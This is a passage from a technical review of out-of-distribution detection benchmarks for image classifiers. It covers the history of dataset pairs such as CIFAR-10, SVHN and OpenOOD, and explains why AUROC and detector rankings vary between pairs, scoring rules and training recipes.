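Hendrycks and Gimpel wanted to define standard tasks for the field. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, they took OOD images from SUN, a collection of photographs of 397 kinds of scene, and used random noise as a second test. For MNIST, they used handwritten characters, printed letters, greyscale CIFAR-10 images and noise. They resized images where necessary. Their only stated reason for choosing scenes was that they wanted realistic images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that they reused existing datasets because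 earlier work on anomaly detection with deep classifiers often relied on low-quality or proprietary data.

Liang and colleagues tested ODIN the same way, but replaced SUN with Tiny ImageNet, LSUN and iSUN (a set of 8,925 images from SUN). They converted all the images to 32 × 32 pixels and released them with their code.

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, also used these OOD datasets and added a test that pooled all the real images, so a detector had to use one threshold for every source, as it would in deployment. Yu and Aizawa (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy*, used the files from the ODIN release. In 2021, Tajwar and colleagues, in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, still referred readers to that release for LSUN and Tiny ImageNet.

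SVHN and CIFAR-100 came into use as OOD datasets for CIFAR-10 around 2018. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021) lists the pairs used in earlier papers, with SVHN in a 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues and CIFAR-100 in the paper that introduced outlier exposure.

### What each pair tests

With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, CIFAR-100 tests whether a detector flags new kinds of object in the same kind of picture. LSUN tests whether it flags images of scenes, such as bedrooms, instead of foreground objects. SVHN tests whether it flags content unrelated to the training classes.

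These descriptions are mostly later interpretations. The only reason Liang and colleagues gave for their choice was that they followed Hendrycks and Gimpel. Zhang and colleagues gave the clearest rationale years later, when they sorted the datasets by content.

Ahmed and Courville object to tests with scenes and house numbers but allow that these may have some value as a very preliminary check. The check is worth running because a detector that misses house numbers has a serious problem, and some detectors do miss them. ODIN missed about half of the SVHN images in the experiment by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues described above. Passing the check is not enough, however, since a detector that catches house numbers may still miss a pickup truck.

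### How much convenience decided

Equal image size explains some of the choices. CIFAR-100 and SVHN images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10, so a CIFAR-10 classifier can process them without conversion. Researchers have to crop or shrink LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images first, but Liang and colleagues had already done this and put the results online, which probably did more to spread the two datasets than any argument for using them.

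Other choices also seem to have been made for convenience. Tajwar and colleagues list STL-10 as an OOD dataset, although they note that it has almost the same classes as CIFAR-10. According to Zhang and colleagues, the PyTorch-OOD library still included the shrunken LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images in 2023, despite known resizing artefacts. They also report that iNaturalist and Textures became popular OOD datasets for ImageNet after a single 2021 paper used them.

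The ID datasets have a similar history. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) lists seven that are common in OOD detection, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. All seven were designed for image classification.

### The OpenOOD groups

Yang and colleagues designed OpenOOD to give researchers a common set of tests. Version 1.5 has four in-distribution (ID) datasets. One of them, ImageNet-200, is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K for experiments with less computing power.

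| ID dataset | Near-OOD datasets | Far-OOD datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

Zhang and colleagues do not use LSUN. They excluded the shrunken version because of its artefacts and use Places365 for scenes instead. In the far group for the CIFAR datasets, SVHN replaces the FashionMNIST of the first OpenOOD. A detector's score for a group is its average AUROC over the datasets in that group.

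CIFAR-100 suits the near group for CIFAR-10 because the two share a source, which Zhang and colleagues argue minimizes the covariate shift between them. A detector can't rely on differences in the camera or in how the photographs were shrunk, so it has to react to the new classes. For the same reason, they include at least one dataset from the same source as the ID dataset in every near group. For ImageNet, this is SSB-hard, whose categories come from the larger collection ImageNet-21K.

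Tiny ImageNet shows objects, as CIFAR-10 does, but it comes from a different source. The near-OOD score for CIFAR-10 therefore averages one test with very little covariate shift and another, Tiny ImageNet, with somewhat more. Ahmed and Courville are wary of tests that use a different source, even when the content is similar, because every dataset has quirks from the way people collected and selected its images.

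### Holding out classes

The alternative is to split the classes of a single dataset, training on some and using the others as OOD data. This is the usual method in open-set recognition, which has nearly the same goal as OOD detection but developed separately.

Researchers used both designs from the start. Hendrycks and Gimpel used separate datasets for images, but for one group of text experiments they held out topics from the same collection because they wanted OOD examples similar to the training data. For instance, they trained a classifier on 15 of 20 newsgroup subjects and treated posts on the other five as OOD.

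Liang and colleagues also split CIFAR-100 at random into 80 training classes (CIFAR-80) and 20 OOD classes (CIFAR-20), as an extension of their main tests. The table shows AUROC for one of their networks trained on CIFAR-80.

| OOD dataset | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20 | 76.6% | 77.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 83.4% | 96.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunken | 76.8% | 91.7% |
| LSUN, cropped | 84.6% | 96.2% |
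| LSUN, shrunken | 77.5% | 91.8% |
| iSUN | 76.1% | 90.5% |

ODIN improved on MSP by between 11.6 and 14.9 points when the OOD images came from another dataset, but by only 1.2 points when they came from CIFAR-100 itself. Testing only on CIFAR-20 would therefore make the two detectors look about equal, even though ODIN did much better on the other datasets. This difference between datasets can't be seen from MSP's results alone, because MSP did about as well on CIFAR-20 as on the shrunken images.

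Ahmed and Courville's results show why it matters to repeat the hold-out test for every class. They measured average precision, the estimate of AUPR described earlier, with the held-out class as the positive class. In CIFAR-10, the held-out class makes up 10% of the test images, so a random detector would score about 10%. MSP averaged 34.9%, but its score was 49.1% when the held-out class was deer and only 14.1% when it was automobile. Automobiles were probably hard to detect because trucks were still among the training classes.

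Finer distinctions were harder still. On Ahmed and Courville's six kinds of spider from ImageNet, MSP averaged 21.2%, compared with 16.7% for a random detector.

Kim and colleagues split CIFAR-100 using its 20 groups of five classes. The flowers group, for example, contains orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. From each group, they picked two classes at random for training and used the other three as near-OOD data, which gave 40 ID classes (CIFAR-40) and 60 near-OOD classes (CIFAR-60). For far-OOD data, they used SVHN, Textures, noise and a new version of LSUN, which they shrank again to avoid the artefacts.

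In this design, every near-OOD class shares its group with two training classes. Training on CIFAR-10 and testing on CIFAR-100 doesn't guarantee a similar training class, since CIFAR-10 contains nothing like CIFAR-100's oranges. But the groups are only a rough guide to resemblance. One group consists of lawn mowers, rockets, streetcars, tanks and tractors, so rockets can count as near-OOD because the classifier was trained on lawn mowers.

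Kim and colleagues split ImageNet in a similar way using WordNet, which arranges words in a tree. For example, can openers were candidates for the near group because plungers were a training class and both are hand tools.

The main objection to holding out classes is that it makes the problem smaller. Zhang and colleagues say the common practice of training on six CIFAR-10 classes and testing on the other four is too simple to represent real use. Yang and colleagues add that holding out classes forces researchers to train on a non-standard dataset, while complete datasets let them use existing models. Zhang and colleagues left the ImageNet training set unchanged so that anyone can test a published ImageNet classifier. Holding out each ImageNet class in turn would mean training 1,000 classifiers.

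The argument about size is convincing for six classes, but less so for CIFAR-40 or CIFAR-80. The compute needed for retraining is a bigger obstacle, and it grows with the dataset. CIFAR-100 and SSB-hard are reasonable compromises because their images come from nearly the same source as the training data and the training set stays complete, but they give researchers less control over how closely each OOD class resembles the training classes.

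### How consistent the choices have been

Zhang and colleagues compared the test settings of more than 100 recent papers on OOD detection and open-set recognition from major machine learning and computer vision conferences. They found no consistent pattern in which OOD datasets the papers paired with a given ID dataset, and several papers used datasets with known flaws. The open-set recognition papers were more consistent, but their tests were small. The inconsistency continued after the first version of OpenOOD was released.

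Results are hard to compare across papers that use different dataset pairs. Being free to choose the pairs also allows selective reporting, and Yang and colleagues complain that some papers give results only for datasets on which their method does well. Even papers that use the same pair may prepare the images differently.

According to Krumpl and colleagues, ImageNet-1K had become the default ID dataset by 2026. They list SSB, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O, OpenImage-O, Places365 and Textures as frequent OOD datasets for it, and describe the earlier practice as pairing CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with SVHN, LSUN, Places365, Textures and Tiny ImageNet. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) still includes the CIFAR datasets and SVHN, so the older pairs remain in use, though one paper isn't enough to establish how common they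 are.

Researchers also still commonly hold out classes when the task is to tell similar things apart, splitting datasets of bird species, aircraft models or car models. Krumpl and colleagues consider these datasets too small for reliable statistics.

### A dataset built for the purpose

Krumpl and colleagues designed ICONIC-444 for OOD detection, to replace datasets borrowed from other tasks. They collected the images with a prototype industrial sorting machine. Objects slide down a chute, and a camera photographs each one in free fall against a blue background. The dataset has more than 3.1 million images in 444 classes, of which 387 are food and 57 are other things, such as glass and stones.

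There are four ID tasks of increasing breadth: 7 classes of almond products, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seeds and kernels, and 324 classes of undamaged food. Each task has four groups of OOD images. The table shows the AUROC of MSP and of GRAM, a detector that looks for abnormal patterns in a network's intermediate layers, averaged over the four tasks and two kinds of network.

| Group | OOD images | MSP | GRAM |
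|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Food classes outside the ID task | 79.90% | 88.13% |
| Far | Non-food objects from the same machine | 85.90% | 94.03% |
| Extreme | ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365, Textures | 81.02% | 99.99% |
| Synthetic | 25 types, including simulated camera failures and corrupted data | 77.65% | 99.88% |

The near and far images come from the same camera and have the same background, so the two groups differ in their objects. In OpenOOD's far groups, the objects and the source change together, which happens here only in the extreme group. GRAM separated this group almost perfectly, but MSP detected it less well than the far group, so a larger overall difference did not make detection easier for every method.

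The near group includes every food outside the task, so for the wheat task it contains coffee and beans as well as rye. The near or far label is also a poor guide to how often a detector accepts a particular class. On the almond task, at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, GRAM accepted 93.4% of rye flakes, a near class, and 90.6% of wood pellets, a far class.

Krumpl and colleagues argue that accepting 95% of ID images is too lenient a standard for this kind of work, because a food producer can't afford to throw away 5% of good products. They therefore also report the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 99% of ID images. For MSP on the far group, this share was 82.5%, compared with 60.7% at the 95% threshold.

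Detectors rank very differently on ICONIC-444 than on OpenOOD. GRAM was the best of 22 methods on ICONIC-444, but Zhang and colleagues measured a near-OOD AUROC of only 61.7% for it on ImageNet-1K. ASH, which removes many activations in a late layer, scored 78.2% on the same ImageNet-1K test, the highest of the methods that work on an already trained classifier. On the near group of ICONIC-444, ASH's two variants scored 78.9% and 64.5%.

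The two benchmarks used different networks, which may explain part of the reversal. Krumpl and colleagues think the data matter too. They believe the very uniform images in ICONIC-444 help methods that examine a network's internal features, while ImageNet's variety favours methods like ASH, which were often developed on ImageNet. ICONIC-444 is therefore a good test for a sorting machine, but its results may not carry over to ordinary photographs.

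### Near, far and farther objects

Object detection needs a different test because a model has to find objects in an image as well as name them. In the usual benchmark, researchers train a model on Pascal-VOC, which has 20 object categories, or on BDD100k, a dataset of driving scenes. They then run it on images from COCO and Open Images that they assume contain no ID objects. Every object the model detects in these images should then be a mistake, and AUROC measures how well an OOD detector flags these mistakes.

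*FindMeIfYouCan* points out that this method leaves out of the score any unknown object the model overlooks. One model trained on BDD100k produced no detections in 59% of the Open Images pictures, so its AUROC described only the remaining 41%. The new benchmark therefore also measures how many unknown objects a model finds and how many it mistakes for known ones. It also excludes pictures that turned out to contain ID objects.

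The OOD images for Pascal-VOC were divided by category and then checked by eye. The near sets include images of foxes, zebras, laptops and beds, which resemble the dogs, horses, televisions and couches in Pascal-VOC. The near and far sets contain between 908 and 1,179 images each. Two larger sets for BDD100k form the "farther" group because their images are less similar to BDD100k's in CLIP's feature space.

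Models found near objects, which more closely resemble familiar classes, more easily than far or farther ones, but also mistook them for a familiar class more often. The results for the farther group are harder to interpret because they involve models trained on a different dataset, so a difference between far and farther could come from the training data as well as from the distance.

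## Why AUROC differs so much between pairs

The same detector can have an AUROC above 90% on one dataset pair and close to chance on another. Part of the difference comes from how closely the OOD images resemble the ID images, but the classifier and the scoring rule also matter, sometimes more.

### The baseline scores

The table shows the AUROC of MSP, averaged over ten runs, in the 2018 experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues. Many later detectors do better, but the figures are still useful because they cover many pairs with a single method.

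| OOD dataset | ID: CIFAR-10 | ID: CIFAR-100 | ID: SVHN | ID: Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | – | 75.4% | 98.0% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.9% | – | – | – |
| SVHN | 91.8% | 71.4% | – | 80.8% |
| LSUN | 89.1% | 70.7% | 97.8% | 74.2% |
| Places365 | 87.8% | 74.2% | 98.1% | 76.9% |
| Textures | 88.4% | 73.8% | 97.5% | 70.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 94.7% | 64.7% | 98.2% | 33.7% |

Excluding noise, AUROC varies by less than five points within each of the first three columns. Switching the ID dataset from CIFAR-100 to SVHN raises AUROC by more than 20 points for every OOD dataset the two columns share. For these pairs, AUROC depended more on the ID dataset than on the OOD dataset.

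In the table, swapping the datasets in a pair changes the AUROC, even though the two sets of images are just as different either way. The AUROC is 87.9% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, but 75.4% in reverse. A far dataset can even be harder to detect than a near one. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, house numbers were harder to detect than the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, and random noise was harder still. The Tiny ImageNet classifier was usually more confident on noise than on its own test images.

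The asymmetry between the two CIFAR datasets also appears in other papers. Winkens and colleagues list 86.4% and 77.1% for MSP, and *No True State-of-the-Art?* lists 86.7% and 78.1%. The asymmetry between CIFAR-10 and SVHN varies more between papers. Hendrycks and colleagues measured 91.8% with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and 98.0% with SVHN, but *No True State-of-the-Art?* lists 95.0% and 95.5%. The two papers used different networks, and Hendrycks and colleagues also used about eight times as many SVHN training images.

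OpenOOD v1.5 confirms that far datasets can be harder to detect than near ones. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC for MSP of 80.27% on the near group and 77.76% on the far group. The standard deviations over three training runs were 0.11 and 0.44 points, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the gap. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, the AUROC was higher on the far group, as expected (90.73%, against 88.03% on the near group).

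Individual datasets don't always follow the group averages. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, the CIFAR-100 classifier had a slightly higher AUROC on SVHN (80.7%) than on CIFAR-10 (78.1%). But the CIFAR-10 classifier had a much lower AUROC on CelebA (74.3%) than on CIFAR-100 (86.7%), even though CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces, which look nothing like any of the ten classes in CIFAR-10.

### How much the scores overlap

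AUROC depends only on how the OOD scores and the ID scores overlap. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions) with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and the OOD mean is higher by $d$ standard deviations. If we draw one score from each set, the difference between them also follows a bell curve, with mean $d\sigma$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

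$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{OOD}} > S_{\text{ID}}) = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, which gives the share of the distribution below a given point. AUROC is 50% when the means are equal, 76% for $d = 1$, 92% for $d = 2$ and 98% for $d = 3$.

MSP scores do not follow bell curves, because most ID images have a top probability close to 100%. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the formula still holds if some order-preserving transformation turns both sets of scores into bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, SVHN against CIFAR-10 in the table has a separation of about 2.9 standard deviations, CIFAR-10 against SVHN has 2.0, and CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 has 1.0.

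The assumption is only roughly right. It implies an FPR95 of 37% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where Hendrycks and colleagues measured 28.8%, and 75% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, where they measured 64.9%.

The formula also implies that a one-point gain in AUROC requires a larger increase in $d$ when AUROC is already high. Going from 75% to 76% takes an increase of about 0.05, while going from 97% to 98% takes about 0.24. Two detectors can therefore differ considerably in separation on an easy pair and still have nearly equal AUROCs.

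### Averages over mixed test sets

An OOD test set often contains some images that resemble the training data and others that don't. Its AUROC is then a weighted average. If a share $w_i$ of the OOD images belongs to part $i$, a randomly drawn OOD image comes from that part with probability $w_i$, and it outscores a random ID image with probability $\text{AUROC}_i$. Adding up the parts gives

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_i w_i \, \text{AUROC}_i$$

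This is exact for any distribution of scores, as long as the detector and the ID images stay the same.

In a hypothetical test set, 80% of the images look nothing like the training data, and a detector has an AUROC of 95% on them. The other 20% closely resemble the training data, and its AUROC on them is 60%. The pooled AUROC is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88%, even though the detector is only slightly better than chance on one image in five.

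CIFAR-100, for example, has 100 test images for each of its 100 classes, so its AUROC is the plain average of the 100 per-class AUROCs. As described earlier, Winkens and colleagues found that some of these classes had an AUROC below 50% for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The same detector would have a lower AUROC on a test set with more leopards and fewer oranges.

A group's score also depends on how its datasets are weighted. OpenOOD gives SSB-hard and NINCO equal weight in the near group for ImageNet, but pooling their images would give SSB-hard 89% of the weight because it is much larger. If a detector had an AUROC of 70% on SSB-hard and 80% on NINCO, its group score would be 75% with equal weights and 71% with pooled images.

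When OOD is the positive class, the FPR95 of a combined OOD set isn't the weighted average of the FPR95s of its subsets. The threshold is set so that 95% of all the OOD images together are detected, so adding a hard subset moves the threshold for the easy ones too. When ID is the positive class, the threshold depends only on ID scores, so the weighted average is exact.

### Features a classifier never had to learn

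Like Long and colleagues, Winkens and colleagues argue that training only requires a classifier to learn enough to separate its own classes, so it can miss what makes an OOD image unusual.

In an illustrative dataset with two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, the two ID classes differ in $x_1$, and the OOD points differ from both in $x_2$. A network trained only to classify can ignore $x_2$, in which case its features don't capture what is unusual about the OOD points. The AUROC was 67% with classification training alone and 100% after contrastive training.

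Winkens and colleagues then measured the effect on real images, using a detector that checks how typical an image's features are of each class. The table compares ordinary training with contrastive training plus label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence.

| Pair | Ordinary training | Contrastive training and label smoothing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 63.9% | 78.3% | 14.4 points |
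| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 81.1% | 92.9% | 11.8 points |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 96.7% | 99.5% | 2.8 points |

The gain was smallest for the far pair. Ordinary features were already good enough to detect most house numbers, so there was less room for improvement.

Winkens and colleagues also trained each network five times to check whether the same OOD images were hard each time. For every OOD image, they calculated the percentage of ID test images that the network scored as less unusual. With ordinary training, the standard deviation of this percentage across runs averaged 20.7 points for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, but only 6.7 points for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. A CIFAR-100 image that one network flagged, such as a wolf, could therefore easily pass as normal in another. They suggest that ordinary training produces the features needed to detect near-OOD images only by chance.

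Missing features help to explain why swapping the ID and OOD datasets changes the score, because the swap requires a new classifier, trained on different images to make different distinctions. But missing features can't be the main reason that CIFAR-100 is the harder ID dataset. A classifier with 100 classes has to learn more distinctions than one with ten, which should make it better at detecting new objects, as in Long and colleagues' experiment with dog breeds. Distance doesn't explain the difference either. The average CLP is higher when CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset, which means that the OOD images are nearer and should be harder to detect.

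### The number of classes and the classifier's accuracy

A likely reason is that CIFAR-100 classifiers are less certain about their own test images. In OpenOOD v1.5, the same type of network classified 95.06% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but only 77.25% of CIFAR-100 test images. MSP therefore gives difficult ID images scores similar to those of unfamiliar images.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured this confusion directly in 56 ResNet-50 ImageNet classifiers trained with different methods. They calculated AUROC separately for ID images that the classifier got right and those it got wrong. The KNN detector measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest training examples, while GRAM checks the classifier's intermediate layers.

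| Detector | OOD against correctly classified ID images | OOD against misclassified ID images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72% | 67.70% |
| KNN | 89.13% | 83.96% |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% |

The rule for mixed test sets also applies to the ID images, so the two columns are weighted by the classifier's accuracy and error rate. As a rough illustration, suppose MSP's two figures held for every classifier. A classifier with 95% accuracy would have an AUROC of 0.95 × 90.72 + 0.05 × 67.70 = 89.6%, and one with 77% accuracy would have 85.4%. This difference of about four points, due to accuracy alone, is roughly half of the gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 on OpenOOD's near groups and a third of the gap on the far groups. The true effect is probably larger, because a CIFAR-100 classifier is also likely to be less confident on the images it gets right.

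More classes also give an OOD image more chances to resemble one of them. ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K share the same OOD datasets in OpenOOD, so comparing them partly tests this effect. Zhang and colleagues found that MSP's AUROC on the near group fell from 83.34% with 200 classes to 76.02% with 1,000, and on the far group from 90.13% to 85.23%. However, accuracy also fell by ten points and the networks were different, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

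*No True State-of-the-Art?* reduced the amount of training data while keeping the classes fixed. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the classifier's accuracy fell from 95.75% to 82.21%. The table shows the effect on MSP.

| OOD dataset | All training data | 10% of training data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.7% | 77.8% |
| SVHN | 95.0% | 60.5% |
| LSUN, shrunken | 93.2% | 81.2% |
| CelebA | 74.3% | 75.4% |

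House numbers went from the easiest of these datasets to the hardest, so a far dataset can become harder than a near one simply because the classifier has seen less data. Lower confidence on ID images can't fully explain this reversal, since the ID images are the same in every row. The weaker classifier must also have become more confident on house numbers relative to faces.

A more accurate classifier does not always make a better detector. In Krumpl and colleagues' experiment, average AUROC rose with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, and then fell slightly. Neither trend was strong, with rank correlations of 0.38 below that point and −0.08 above it. Most of the less accurate models had gone through adversarial training, which makes a network resistant to deliberately altered images. The rise may be due as much to that training as to accuracy.

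The gains in accuracy above the baseline came from methods such as blending pairs of training images. Krumpl and colleagues found that strong versions of these methods compress the network's features and narrow the range of its largest raw outputs, which makes ID and OOD images harder to separate.

### Image statistics and the likelihood failure

Images also differ in low-level statistics, such as brightness, contrast and smoothness, which a program can measure without recognising any object. Zhang and colleagues give this as one reason that digits, textures and scenes are easier for a CIFAR-10 classifier to detect. Such differences help only if they make the detector rate the images as more likely to be OOD, and they seem to have the opposite effect on one well-known type of detector.

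This detector uses a generative model, which learns how probable an image is instead of learning to classify it. PixelCNN++ does so one pixel at a time, predicting each pixel from the ones before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

The OOD score is the negative logarithm of this probability, divided by the number of pixels $n$, so an improbable image gets a high score. This seems natural, since OOD images should be improbable under a model of the ID data.

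Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 100% on Gaussian noise, 76.4% on LSUN, 69.4% on Textures and 52.4% on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it was 15.8%, far below chance. The model assigned a higher probability to the house number than to the CIFAR-10 image in more than four out of five comparisons, although its training data contained no house numbers. Winkens and colleagues mention that Nalisnick and colleagues found the same surprising result for other generative models.

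An AUROC of 15.8% means the score separates the two datasets fairly well, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on SVHN to 84.2% but lower it on LSUN from 76.4% to 23.6%, so a user who doesn't know which OOD images to expect can't fix the detector this way.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain the result. A plausible explanation is that images of house numbers have large areas of similar colour, so each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours. A picture of a frog in the grass has much more detail, so the model has to spread its probability over many possibilities.

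A biased coin shows how an unusual result can be more probable than a normal one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, 100 tosses will usually give about 60 heads, because so many different sequences have about that number. But the single most probable sequence is 100 heads in a row, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. A detector that flagged improbable sequences would therefore treat 100 heads as the most normal result.

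Smoothness doesn't explain every AUROC below chance. PixelCNN++ also had one, 44.2%, on noise in which every value is at one of two extremes. Such noise is neither smooth nor predictable. The low AUROC may have to do with how the model assigns probability to extreme pixel values.

### The scoring rule

Whether near or far is harder can depend on the scoring rule, even with the same classifier. Zhang and colleagues applied many rules to the same CIFAR-100 networks, so the differences in the next table come from the rules alone. EBO, an energy-based score, combines all the classifier's raw outputs into one number. RMDS compares an image's distance from each class with its distance from the training data as a whole, and ViM combines the raw outputs with a measure of how unusual the features are.

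| Scoring rule | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Far minus near |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.27% | 77.76% | −2.5 points |
| EBO | 80.91% | 79.77% | −1.1 points |
| ODIN | 79.90% | 79.28% | −0.6 points |
| RMDS | 80.15% | 82.92% | +2.8 points |
| ViM | 74.98% | 81.70% | +6.7 points |
| GRAM | 51.66% | 73.36% | +21.7 points |

MSP, EBO and ODIN use the classifier's outputs, and they did worse on the far group than on the near group. RMDS, ViM and GRAM use the network's internal features and did better on the far group than on the near group. The features evidently contain information about far images that the outputs lose. But a rule can also score higher on the far group because it is poor at near-OOD detection. GRAM has by far the largest difference between the groups in the table, yet it is barely better than chance on the near group and worse than MSP on the far group.

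One possible reason for MSP's result is that near images resemble several ID classes. A CIFAR-100 classifier has classes for wolves and foxes but not for dogs. If it divides its probability for a dog image between those two classes, the top probability falls and MSP flags the image. A house number resembles none of the classes, but ordinary training doesn't force the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all 100. It may give most of the probability to one class because of an accidental similarity.

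The training objective also affects whether near or far datasets are harder. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) trained the same type of network on CIFAR-100 with four objectives. With cross-entropy, the standard objective for classifiers, near and far AUROC were almost equal, at 80.94% and 80.46%. With average precision loss, which trains the network to rank the right images first for each class, far was harder, at 77.68% against 79.32% for near. With triplet loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes others apart, far was easier, at 80.50% against 76.95%.

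Triplet loss restored the expected order mainly by making near-OOD detection worse, since its far-OOD score matched cross-entropy's. Its classification accuracy was also eight points lower. Genç and colleagues gave each objective a scoring rule suited to its outputs, so their results can't show how much training and scoring each contributed.

A small change in the rule can fix a particular failure. MSP uses only the top probability, regardless of how the rest is distributed. Suppose a network with four classes gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01 for one image, and 0.50, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.16 for another. MSP gives both images the same score. The second is arguably more likely to be out-of-distribution, because all four classes have substantial probability, while two classes have almost none for the first image.

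Hendrycks and colleagues tried a score that accounts for this by measuring how far all the probabilities are from uniform. On Tiny ImageNet against Gaussian noise, it raised AUROC from 76.5% to 97.1%. Their network had already learned from auxiliary outliers to give uniform probabilities to unfamiliar images, so the gain could be smaller for an ordinary classifier.

### Rankings change with the dataset

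If scoring rules respond differently to different OOD images, the best detector on one pair may do poorly on another. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar and colleagues tested this on 16 dataset pairs, using a standard training procedure and no OOD data for tuning. They compared MSP, ODIN, their own method, and the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, allowing for how much the features normally vary.

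No method beat any other on all 16 pairs. The Mahalanobis detector came closest, with a higher AUROC than MSP on 14 pairs and than ODIN on 12. When Tajwar and colleagues used only 10% of the training data, the detector beat MSP on 7 pairs and ODIN on only 3. They think it did worse because it has to estimate how all the features vary together, which takes a lot of data.

The table shows AUROC for some of these pairs.

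| Pair | Training data | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 100% | 86.7% | 85.6% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 100% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 100% | 78.1% | 78.5% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 100% | 80.7% | 81.2% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 10% | 77.8% | 79.0% | 72.7% |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 10% | 60.5% | 55.5% | 89.7% |

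Some changes in rank are too small to mean much. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN with all the data, the three detectors were within a point of each other. Other changes are large. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, the Mahalanobis detector was about seven points better than ODIN on SVHN but three points worse on CIFAR-10.

Tajwar and colleagues also built two artificial datasets to show that such reversals don't depend on implementation details. In each dataset, a linear classifier perfectly separates two ID classes of points on a plane. Tajwar and colleagues compared MSP with a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training point.

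In one dataset, the ID classes are clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the OOD points are around (6.5, 6.5). The OOD points are far from all the training data, so the distance detector had an AUROC of 100%. But they are also far from the boundary between the classes, on the side of the second cluster. A linear classifier is more confident about points farther from its boundary, so it was more confident on every OOD point than on any ID point, which gave MSP an AUROC of 0%.

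In the other dataset, the OOD points are close to the boundary, where the classifier is unsure, and MSP had an AUROC of 100%. The distance detector had only 32.5%, because a few unusual ID points are right next to the OOD points. Using the smaller of the average distances to the two classes raised this to 100%. Averaging over both classes lowered it to 0%, because the OOD points are between them. Even how distances are combined can therefore decide the result.

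In a larger benchmark, Zhang and colleagues also found no method that was consistently best across their four ID datasets. ASH was 10.5 points better than MSP on the far group for ImageNet-1K but 12.8 points worse on the near group for CIFAR-10. KNN was 2.6 points better than MSP on the near group for CIFAR-10 but 4.9 points worse on the near group for ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear winner partly to researchers evaluating the methods inconsistently. The artificial datasets suggest that better evaluation would not produce one, because each rule assumes something about where OOD data lie, and no assumption fits every pair.

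### Rankings change with the training recipe

The gap between two detectors can also change when the datasets stay the same. Zhang and colleagues retrained their ImageNet-200 classifier with RegMixup, which adds blends of two images to the training data. On the near group, MSP improved from 83.34% to 84.13%, while ASH fell from 82.38% to 79.38%. With AugMix, which combines several altered versions of each image, ASH rose from 78.17% to 82.16% on ImageNet-1K, while MSP rose only from 76.02% to 77.49%.

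Krumpl and colleagues studied this more systematically with their 56 classifiers. They tested 21 detectors on near, far, extreme (handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing) and synthetic OOD data. They then used an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in results among its possible causes.

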